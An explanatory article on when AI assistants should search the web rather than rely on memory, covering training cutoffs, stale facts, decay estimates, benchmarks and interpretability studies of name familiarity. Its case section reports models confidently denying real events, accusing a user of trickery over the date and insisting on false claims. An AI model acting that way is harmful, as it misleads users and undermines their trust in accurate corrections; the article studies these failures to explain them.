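# When an AI assistant should search the web instead of answering from memory

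## What does a language model know from memory, and up to what date?

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. An assistant can answer a question from memory, meaning from what its model learned in training, or it can search the web first and answer from the pages it finds. The two answers sometimes differ because training stops on a fixed date and the model's memory doesn't include later changes. An answer from memory about who holds an office, what a subscription costs or which version of a program is newest may be months out of date. Searching for the year the French Revolution began, however, mostly adds delay. The search decision is the choice between memory and search for each question. It depends first of all on what the model's memory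 contains and up to what date.

### How training puts facts into a model

A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Training software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, training lowers the average of −log *p* over trillions of tokens.

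A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia appears all over the web, and weights that predict such sentences well have in effect stored the fact. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. The weights hold no separate record of each fact with its source and date. Sentences from 2015 and 2025 adjust the same weights, and the more often the training text repeats a statement, the more it tends to affect them.

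*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes three stages of training. A model first trains on text scraped from the internet, then on high-quality specialist text, and finally learns to act as an assistant, reason and use tools. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar outline for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was trained on a mix of public internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models.

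When training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) points out that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, while retraining a large model costs far too much for developers to keep pace. People therefore keep using a frozen model until its developer releases another.

### What happens when an assistant searches

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot connect to the internet itself. To let it use tools such as web search, the software around it treats text in a particular format as a request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, documents its web search tool in some detail.

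Suppose a user asks who runs a certain company. The software gives the model the question and a note that a search tool is available. The model either starts answering or writes a search call containing a query, such as the company's name and "chief executive". If it writes a search call, the software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the conversation, where the model reads them like any other text. A reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) can then open one of the pages, look for a phrase inside it, or search again with a better query. Finally, it writes an answer with links to its sources, often citing fewer pages than it consulted.

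Search results go into the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. OpenAI limits that window to 128,000 tokens when the model searches. The results never change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same memory as before.

Some products don't let the model decide whether to search. In OpenAI's older interface for developers, the model always searches before it replies, and only the newer one lets it choose. Users of Claude's apps can turn web search off, in which case the model can answer only from memory.

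### How a model learns today's date

A frozen model's weights also can't supply the current date, because they are the same one week after training and two years after. The date has to come from outside the model, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message.

Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its apps. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) examines the one for Claude Opus 4. The prompt begins with the assistant's name and the current date, which the software fills in. Willison says almost every model from every provider gets similar lines. But Anthropic's prompt applies only in its apps. Through the API, which developers use to build their own products, the same model could give Willison only a vague answer about which model it was. Developers who use the API presumably have to supply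 the date too, or leave the model to guess it.

### The training cutoff and the reliable cutoff

Developers often give one date for how recent a model's knowledge is, but Anthropic gives two. *The next generation of Claude Models*, an Anthropic documentation page from October 2025, defines both. The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in the training data. The reliable cutoff, which is the same or earlier, is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable".

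Claude Opus 4 shows how easily the training cutoff and the reliable cutoff get mixed up. Anthropic's model table listed a training cutoff of March 2025, while the system prompt gave the end of January 2025 as the model's reliable cutoff. Willison noticed the discrepancy and guessed that the earlier date was meant to keep the model from answering confidently based on early information from February and March that later proved incomplete. But in July 2025 Anthropic described the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March, which contradicts the prompt. The September version of Anthropic's *Models overview* listed only the training cutoff. By October the table listed both dates under separate labels.

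The distinction matters because ordinary users may see only the later date. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but the company's technical documentation lists the model's reliable cutoff as February 2025. Someone who relies on the help page would trust the model's memory for five months past its reliable cutoff.

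Language models know less about the last months before their training cutoff, mainly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. In a hypothetical case, an event produces 100 web pages in the month it occurs and 20 more in every later month, and the training data ends with March. The data then contains 100 pages about an event from that March, 140 about one from January, and 340 about one from March of the previous year. The newest event gets less than a third as much text as the year-old one, even if they are equally important. Its 100 pages are also all first reports, written before anyone had corrected the details. A model can therefore remember little about an event covered in its training data, or remember it incorrectly.

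### How old copies of the web pull a model's memory back

A model's memory can fall short of the stated date because coverage is thin or, as *Dated Data* documented, because the training text holds many old versions of the same page. Cheng and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tried to find a model's effective cutoff for a given source, which is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned.

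They measured this with perplexity, a standard gauge of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training drives this number down, so a text that resembles much of the training data should score low.

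Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each version through a range of open models, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores, and averaged the rest for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as each model's effective cutoff. They ran a similar test on 500 *New York Times* articles per month from January 2016 to July 2020.

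For some models the method confirmed the official date. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity dipped on Wikipedia text from that month. RedPajamas's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as it was in mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

The training data of these models is open, so the researchers could look for the cause. RedPajamas was also trained on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and a 2023 release of that archive contains many pages that date back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajamas data came from versions older than 2023. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed many near-identical copies, some of which differed only in their spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's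 developers excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from the model's training data, but its memory still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

The Pile models avoided this problem because the dataset's makers deliberately included their March 2020 copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues compared the standard Pythia with a version trained after duplicates were removed, the second version lacked the sharp dip and had an earlier effective cutoff. Model size made no comparable difference, since large and small models within the Pythia family, and within the LLaMA family, reached their lowest point at the same date. This suggests that better handling of the data might fix the problem, but that a bigger model alone would not.

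The result is limited because the paper compares sources rather than subjects. Its example of a person who gets 2022 tax rules from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 is hypothetical, though the mechanism makes such cases plausible. Heavily edited articles also have the most old versions in circulation, so they probably show the effect at its strongest. Low perplexity on a 2019 article does not prove that the model would give a 2019 answer to a direct question.

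The models themselves are also old. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. The 2019 figure for RedPajamas therefore may not apply to current models, about which less information is public. In August 2026, Shankar estimated the training timelines of GPT and Claude models by asking them about dates and their own identity, but calls everything in the analysis an estimate because there is little public information to check it against. Neither study settles whether today's leading models are still biased towards old copies of the web.

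### Current cutoffs

Anthropic's own dates suggest that its models' knowledge of the recent past has improved. The table draws on the documentation already mentioned and on Anthropic's model pages *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Model | Released | Reliable cutoff | Training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
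| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The gap between the two cutoffs shrank from six months to zero in about a year, and the delay before release also shortened. This may be because Anthropic now gives recent text extra weight, much as the Pile did, but that is a guess. The reliable cutoff is also the developer's judgement, and any model trained on the ordinary web still sees less text about events close to its cutoff. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably less reliable about June 2026 than about June 2025.

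In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single cutoff of 30 April 2026, though OpenAI now recommends a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for web search. Google has tended to leave a longer gap between a model's cutoff and its release. Its *Gemini models* page lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an older model from November 2025. Many models have no official cutoff date. Jozefiak (2026), in *How stale is your AI?*, checked 20 models from eight developers in September 2026 and found a published cutoff for only ten.

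The age of a model's memory is the time between its cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model both dates and puts the reliable cutoff at the end of June 2026. On 5 December 2026, the model's memory is 158 days old, a little over five months. GPT-6 Astra's is 219 days old. The gap widens for as long as a model stays in service. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its memory will be fourteen months old. The memory of Opus 4.6, which customers can still use, is already more than eighteen months old.

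## Why do models state outdated facts with confidence?

A web page that names a company's chief executive almost never includes the date when that information will stop being true, so a model trained on the page learns the name but not how long it will stay true. If the company appoints someone else after the training cutoff, the model will still give the old name, as confidently as it gives the capital of Australia. Its answer is then a stale fact, a statement that was true when written but no longer is.

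### How old text produces a confident answer

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 sentences that name the head of a certain company. Of these, 900 name the person who ran it for ten years, and 100 name a successor who took over shortly before the cutoff. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the name in each sentence. That average is lowest, at 0.33 (using natural logarithms), when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, with 90% for the old name and 10% for the new one. A model that put 90% on the successor would be right about the present, but its average would be 2.08, so training would push it back towards the old name.

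If the successor takes over after the training cutoff, all 1,000 sentences give the old name, and the probability the model assigns to it approaches 100%. The model is therefore most confident in the outdated name when its training data contains no record of the change.

Researchers call a model calibrated if statements it gives a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated about its training text, since nine in ten sentences continue with the old name, but it is still wrong about who runs the company. Its confidence reflects how consistently the text agreed and does not account for what happened afterwards.

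This is a simplification, because real models also use clues such as a date elsewhere in the text, and developers can train them to prefer the newer name. But the same thing happens in practice. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) gives an example from Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in July 2023. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, it named Yoshihide Suga, who had left office in October 2021. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity towards the year 2022, it gave the correct answer. So the newer name was apparently already in the weights, but the model produced the older one by default.

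Models can also get a fact right but its date wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) lists examples of this error. In one, the model correctly stated the status of an entry on UNESCO's heritage list but gave the wrong date, December 2011. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the error is. But a model that doesn't know when something became true is less able to judge whether it is still true.

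### How quickly facts go out of date

The simplest estimate treats change as random, with the same small chance every day. If facts of some kind change on average once every *T* years, a fact gets through a short interval *dt* unchanged with probability 1 − *dt*/*T*. Multiplying these probabilities together over *t* years gives $e^{-t/T}$, so the chance of at least one change is

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

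For a model whose memory is six months old, *t* is 0.5. An office that people hold for four years on average has a 12% chance of having changed hands, because 0.5/4 is 0.125 and 1 − e^(−0.125) is about 0.12. A product version that its maker replaces every four months has a 78% chance of being out of date. A birth date never changes, apart from occasional corrections to the record, so *T* is effectively infinite and the chance is close to zero. The table repeats the calculation for older memories and adds a hypothetical price that changes once a year.

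| Kind of fact | Average time between changes | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Never changes | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Office holder | 4 years | 12% | 22% | 31% |
| Price | 1 year | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| Product version | 4 months | 78% | 95% | 99% |

The formula also shows how overconfident a model can become after its cutoff, even if it was well calibrated at the time. Suppose a model is 97% sure of both the office holder and the product version, and 97% was the right level of confidence for each at the cutoff. Six months later, the chance that each statement still holds is 0.97 × e^(−*t*/*T*), which is 86% for the office holder and 22% for the product version.

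Long answers are more likely than short ones to contain a stale fact. An answer that names ten office holders has a 71% chance of containing at least one stale name after six months if the offices change independently, though they often don't, since a change of government replaces a whole cabinet at once. *t* also has to be measured from the date the model's memory actually reflects. If old copies of web pages have set a model's knowledge of a subject back by two years, as Cheng and colleagues found for some older models, *t* is 2.5 rather than 0.5, and the chance that the office has changed hands is 46% rather than 12%.

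The formula fails badly for changes that follow a calendar. The US presidency normally changes hands only on the 20 January after an election. The formula's 12% was therefore far too high for the six months from February to August 2025, and far too low for the six months from October 2024 to April 2025, which contained both an election and an inauguration. In such cases, checking whether a scheduled date falls inside the gap works better. An average can also mislead because it covers very different cases, such as chief executives who stay for twenty years and others who stay for one.

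Few studies measure how often answers change. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out that earlier question sets usually label an answer as either current or outdated, without modelling how often it is expected to change. The best available figures are in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), for which Jiang, Chang and colleagues took the questions whose answers can change from five widely used test sets. They looked up the current answers with an automated web search and counted how many official answers no longer matched on 19 July 2025. For example, one official answer still named China as the most populous country, which is now India. The last column below gives the *T* that each result implies, found by solving the decay formula for *T*.

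| Question set | Released | Changeable answers now outdated | Implied average time between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 17 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 6 years |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 22 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 7 years |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 6 years |

Dataset age explains little of the differences here, although Jiang and colleagues cite it as a partial cause. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart, yet 64% of BoolQ's answers are outdated, compared with 24% for Natural Questions. The subject of the questions seems to matter much more. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the automated search found the right answer only about 90% of the time in a manual check, and a wrong search result can make a correct answer look outdated. SelfAware also reuses questions from older collections,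 so some of its answers were already years old when it was released.

### Three documented cases

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours *Wired* asked several AI assistants about the news. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was free. The search assistant Perplexity also denied it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google got it right.

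*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour because the ChatGPT version it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer because ChatGPT searched the web this time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources.

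The Tow Center's point is good, but it rests on a single retest, made when there was far more coverage to find. Both explanations are partly right. The false statement came from stale memory, and it reached the user because the model did not search. Another recent event besides the attack caused trouble that week. On 6 January, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes how the model made a demonstrably false claim and then insisted on it.

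In the second case, a model was wrong about the date itself. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post: "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025". The model had trained on data only through 2024 and at first had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery and apologised once it could look up the date.

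Google's models had made this mistake before. In April 2025, a developer posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's forum after finding that the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine.

In the third case, Anthropic had to use the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, to tell the model that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in the November 2024 election and was now president. Willison notes that Trump had spent most of the years covered by the training data falsely claiming to have won the 2020 election, and that models had become very good at contradicting this. The statement about the 2024 election was still in the prompt for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without it, the model would deny that Trump was president. Anthropic removed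 the statement in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

The election case is the most informative of the three because missing data can't explain it. Opus 4.6 has a reliable cutoff of May 2025, months after the election and the inauguration. If Willison is right, years of accurate text about 2020 outweighed a few months of text about 2024. But Anthropic may simply have kept the passage from older prompts after it was no longer needed.

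### Why a denial is worse than not knowing

An assistant that says it has no information about an event leaves the user free to look elsewhere, but one that denies the event happened pushes the user from a true belief towards a false one. Perplexity's answer also suggested that any claims of Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation, which gives the user a reason to distrust the reports that would correct the error. CJR argues that such answers risk convincing people that someone has manipulated them.

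The denial is also a mistake in reasoning. A missing record is evidence against an event only if the event would have left a record. This reasoning works for events before the cutoff. If a president had fallen from power in 2019, the training data would contain many reports of it. But the model would have no record of an event after the cutoff whether or not it happened, so the lack of a record is not evidence against it.

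A user's question can itself be evidence that a fact has changed. Suppose a model puts the chance that some president has been captured since its cutoff at 1 in 1,000, and people are 1,000 times more likely to ask about such a capture if it has happened. Once someone asks, the chance that it happened rises to about 1 in 2. The decay formula doesn't account for this because it describes a fact picked at random, while people tend to ask about an office just when it has changed hands. For breaking news, the chance that a remembered answer is out of date can therefore be far higher than the formula gives.

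Models have to reject some premises, because users ask about things that never happened and an assistant that accepts every claim would be easy to mislead. But from memory alone, a model can't tell a true event after its training cutoff from an invented one. The Claude Opus 4 prompt dealt with this by instructing the model neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after January 2025. That rule prevents false denials, but the user still has no answer unless the assistant searches.

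### Does telling a model the date help?

If a model's sense of the present comes from its training, stating the date in the system prompt may only partly correct it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this changes what a model says about the date but hardly affects its underlying behavior.

Researchers used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked the model directly, which gives the stated year. They also tested which verb tense it uses with different years. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and if the year is in the future, it should continue with "will". The implied year is the first year for which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones.

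Across 13 open models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.7 years on the same models. The ten-month gap is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a model can be trained on many old copies of Wikipedia and still have an implied year near the end of its data.

The year the model states developed differently. In OLMo 2, an open model, the most frequent year in the training text was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. Before its training as an assistant, the model gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, with a probability of about 5%. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 50–60%. If Gemini 3 learned its date in a similar way, that would help explain why it was so insistent that the year was 2024, but nobody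 has tested this.

The researchers then stated the current year in the system prompt, testing each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that had seen such prompts in training stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched in 1.7% of cases and never left the range from 2019 to 2030. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its implied year matched for 53% of the targets, the best result of any model tested. Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 30% of the time. Editing a model's weights could change the stated year or the implied year, but not both together.

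This evidence is limited. Most of the target years were decades from the present, while an assistant in use usually needs to adjust its sense of the present by only a year or so. Choosing the right verb tense also differs from knowing who holds an office. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from factual questions instead, they got no clear result. However, the implied year behaved inside the model much as remembered facts do, so it is plausible that the date in a system prompt leaves stale facts largely unchanged.

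The February 2026 blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes how Gemini 3 Pro answered questions when it had the date and search results. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model reasoned that news pages from 2026 looked like satire or an alternate reality. In another case, it reasoned that the question might be a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and tokens treating real news as hypothetical. This is one user's experience with one model.

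Knowing today's date doesn't give a model the facts it is missing, but the model can use the date and its training cutoff to work out *t*, the time since the cutoff, and judge which answers are likely to be out of date.

### FreshQA and its successors

*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early benchmark for changing facts. It has about 600 human-written questions, sorted by how quickly their answers change, and some rest on a false premise. Its maintainers update the answers by hand.

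FreshQA's questions stay the same, and newer models can answer many of them from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested models without internet access on the latest version of FreshQA and on its own questions about recent news. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA but only 20.5% on the recent news. A high FreshQA score therefore no longer shows that an assistant can find current information. Out-of-date answer keys, by contrast, penalise models for correct answers. In the five question sets that Jiang and colleagues checked, GPT-4o mini lost the point for giving the up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of the questions whose answers can change.

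Some benchmarks avoid this by continually adding new questions. *OKBench* (2025) describes two. RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes. The more recent Daily Oracle automatically generates forecasting questions from each day's news.

Recent tests still rely on older questions. In October 2026, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* built a test from 144 fast-changing questions in FreshQA and two similar sets. Of these, 91 are about 2025 and only 21 about 2026. Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, so they could have learned most of the answers in training.

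## Why does recognising a name not show that the model's knowledge is current?

A name becomes familiar to a model because the training text mentions it often, and it stays familiar even if the facts attached to it are thin, out of date or about something else. With this partial recognition, a model that searched only when a question contained an unfamiliar name would miss most cases where its facts about a name are poor or outdated.

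### Four kinds of name

Some names are completely new to a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. An assistant following the rule of searching when a name is unfamiliar would correctly search here.

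A model may also recognise a name but have little information about the person. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. A model can also favour a famous name over a similar but rarer one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, for which a model gave a much higher probability to Elon Musk.

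A model may recognise a well-known name, such as Pennsylvania, but have outdated facts about it. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 who governs the state in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the model's cutoff in September 2022, although Josh Shapiro had since taken over.

Finally, a familiar word can become the name of something new. OpenAI called one of its models o3, and the software company Vercel called an app-building tool v0. In older text, O3 is the formula for ozone, and v0 is a rough first version of a program or a starting speed in physics. If a model was trained before these products existed, both strings appear many times in its training data, but never as product names. Anthropic instructs Claude to treat version-like names such as these as a reason to search.

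Only completely new names reliably look unfamiliar to a model, though some very obscure real names also look unfamiliar. Searching only when a name looks unfamiliar therefore misses half-known names like Karpathy's, and it can't catch changed facts or existing words reused for something new.

### An internal signal for known names

Researchers can partly tell whether a name is familiar to a model from the model's internal activity. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks such a list into thousands of features, each active only for certain kinds of input. One feature might respond to text about basketball and another to French.

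Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows the thing named. They studied Google's open Gemma 2 models and reproduced the findings on Meta's Llama 3.1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete several facts about each. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

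They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. For every feature, they took the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracted the share of known names that did. A feature that was active on 90% of unknown films and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for films. To find a feature that works for all kinds of name, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest:

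$$\text{unknown-name feature} = \arg\max_{j}\ \min_{t}\left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right)$$

Here *f* is the share of names of type *t* that activate feature *j*. Reversing the subtraction gives a known-name feature. The best features of both kinds were in the model's middle layers. The known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

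To test whether the features cause the behaviour they accompany, the researchers also changed the features' activity while the model was answering. They asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every time when they raised the unknown-name feature, and much less often when they removed that feature's direction from the weights. Raising the unknown-name feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while raising the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. On average, though, raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models.

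The features also influence how a model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads draw more strongly on known names, and raising the unknown-name feature weakened them even for a known name. Asking the model whether it was sure it knew a name was less informative, because it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

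Two choices in this study limit what it implies about searching. The researchers discarded names with a single correct fact, which left out some of the clearest cases of partial recognition. They also checked their features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff and found that the unknown-name features were more active on those titles. This is good evidence that new names tend to look unfamiliar to the models, but it doesn't test old names whose facts have changed.

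### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines or answers

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and used it to trace which features led to a given answer. They then tested these findings by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", the kind of plausible guess that training on text prediction rewards. In the chat format, it declined to answer. Features related to sports pushed it towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. Features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant had activated this group. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and the model answers only if something turns it off.

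For Michael Jordan, features that respond to known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers raised the activity of the same features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

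Raising the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same mechanism may explain the wrong answer about Karpathy. The model had named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the default of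 declining to answer, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

The Karpathy case is one error in one model. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. The case therefore shows that a model can answer because a name is familiar, without knowing the answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

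### Tests on other models

A small replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, amplified the Michael Jordan features in a sentence about Michael Batkin, and basketball became the model's top answer. It also found that, in Arabic, the model confidently gave a wrong fact about a familiar name, placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The intervention still worked on this false knowledge.

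Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 are both old by now, but Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested Gemma 4, a newer Google model, on Polish athletes. The experiment compared the model's internal activity for famous athletes with its activity for obscure and invented ones, then pushed the activity in either direction along that difference. Pushing it towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of questions about famous athletes that the model declined from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies instead. Random pushes of the same strength only produced garbled text. The test used 42 athletes per group and derived the direction from those same athletes, so the effect may be smaller for other names.

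Brzezinka also found that in Alibaba's Qwen3 and two Polish model families, Bielik and PLLuM, internal activity differed between real and invented names. Yet the largest model tested in each family didn't decline once in 1,600 answers. An assistant built on such a model would need extra software to use this signal to trigger a search.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that conflicts with Ferrando and colleagues' on the same small Gemma 2 model. The model's internal activity separated real names from invented ones perfectly, and common real names from obscure ones almost perfectly. But amplifying an unknown-name feature up to fifty times had no effect on how often the model declined to answer. The conflict may be due to the feature's location, though this is a guess. Galeone and colleagues amplified one in layer 22 of 26, by which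 point the model may have largely settled on its answer, while Ferrando and colleagues found the best features around layer 9. The evidence that models have a familiarity signal is still clearly stronger than the evidence about how they use it.

These results also show that familiarity comes in degrees. Before any intervention, Gemma 4 declined 81% of questions about obscure real athletes, compared with 64% for invented ones. A rule of searching for unknown names would therefore also trigger searches for many barely known people. It fails for names the model recognises well enough to answer questions about, but not well enough to answer correctly.

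### Past exposure and later change

Familiarity with a name is evidence that it appeared often in the training text, but not that the facts about it are unchanged since then. The chance that a remembered answer is right today is roughly the chance that it was right at the cutoff multiplied by the chance that the fact hasn't changed since. Familiarity helps estimate only the first factor. For example, when Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania, the correct answer to who governed the state changed, but Llama 2's familiarity with Pennsylvania did not.

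Suppose that, at the cutoff, a model's answers were 95% accurate for familiar names and 40% accurate for obscure ones. The table applies the decay formula to these figures for a memory six months old, using the same average times between changes as before.

| Kind of fact | Familiar name | Obscure name |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 95% | 40% |
| Office holder | 84% | 35% |
| Product version | 21% | 9% |

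Recognising the name makes a remembered birth date much more reliable, but it doesn't make a remembered product version reliable. The calculation assumes that facts about famous and obscure things change equally often. If popular products are updated more often than obscure ones, a familiar name would be weak evidence that the model's knowledge is out of date.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence shows which facts have changed. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairpersons and owners, and put them to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, its consistency or internal signs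 of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, little or no better than guessing. An assistant might otherwise rely on these signals to notice that its answer is wrong, though they don't measure familiarity directly.

A simple decay formula did better. It used only how often each post had changed hands and the time since the cutoff, and it reached 0.71 for posts that had changed hands at least once before the cutoff.

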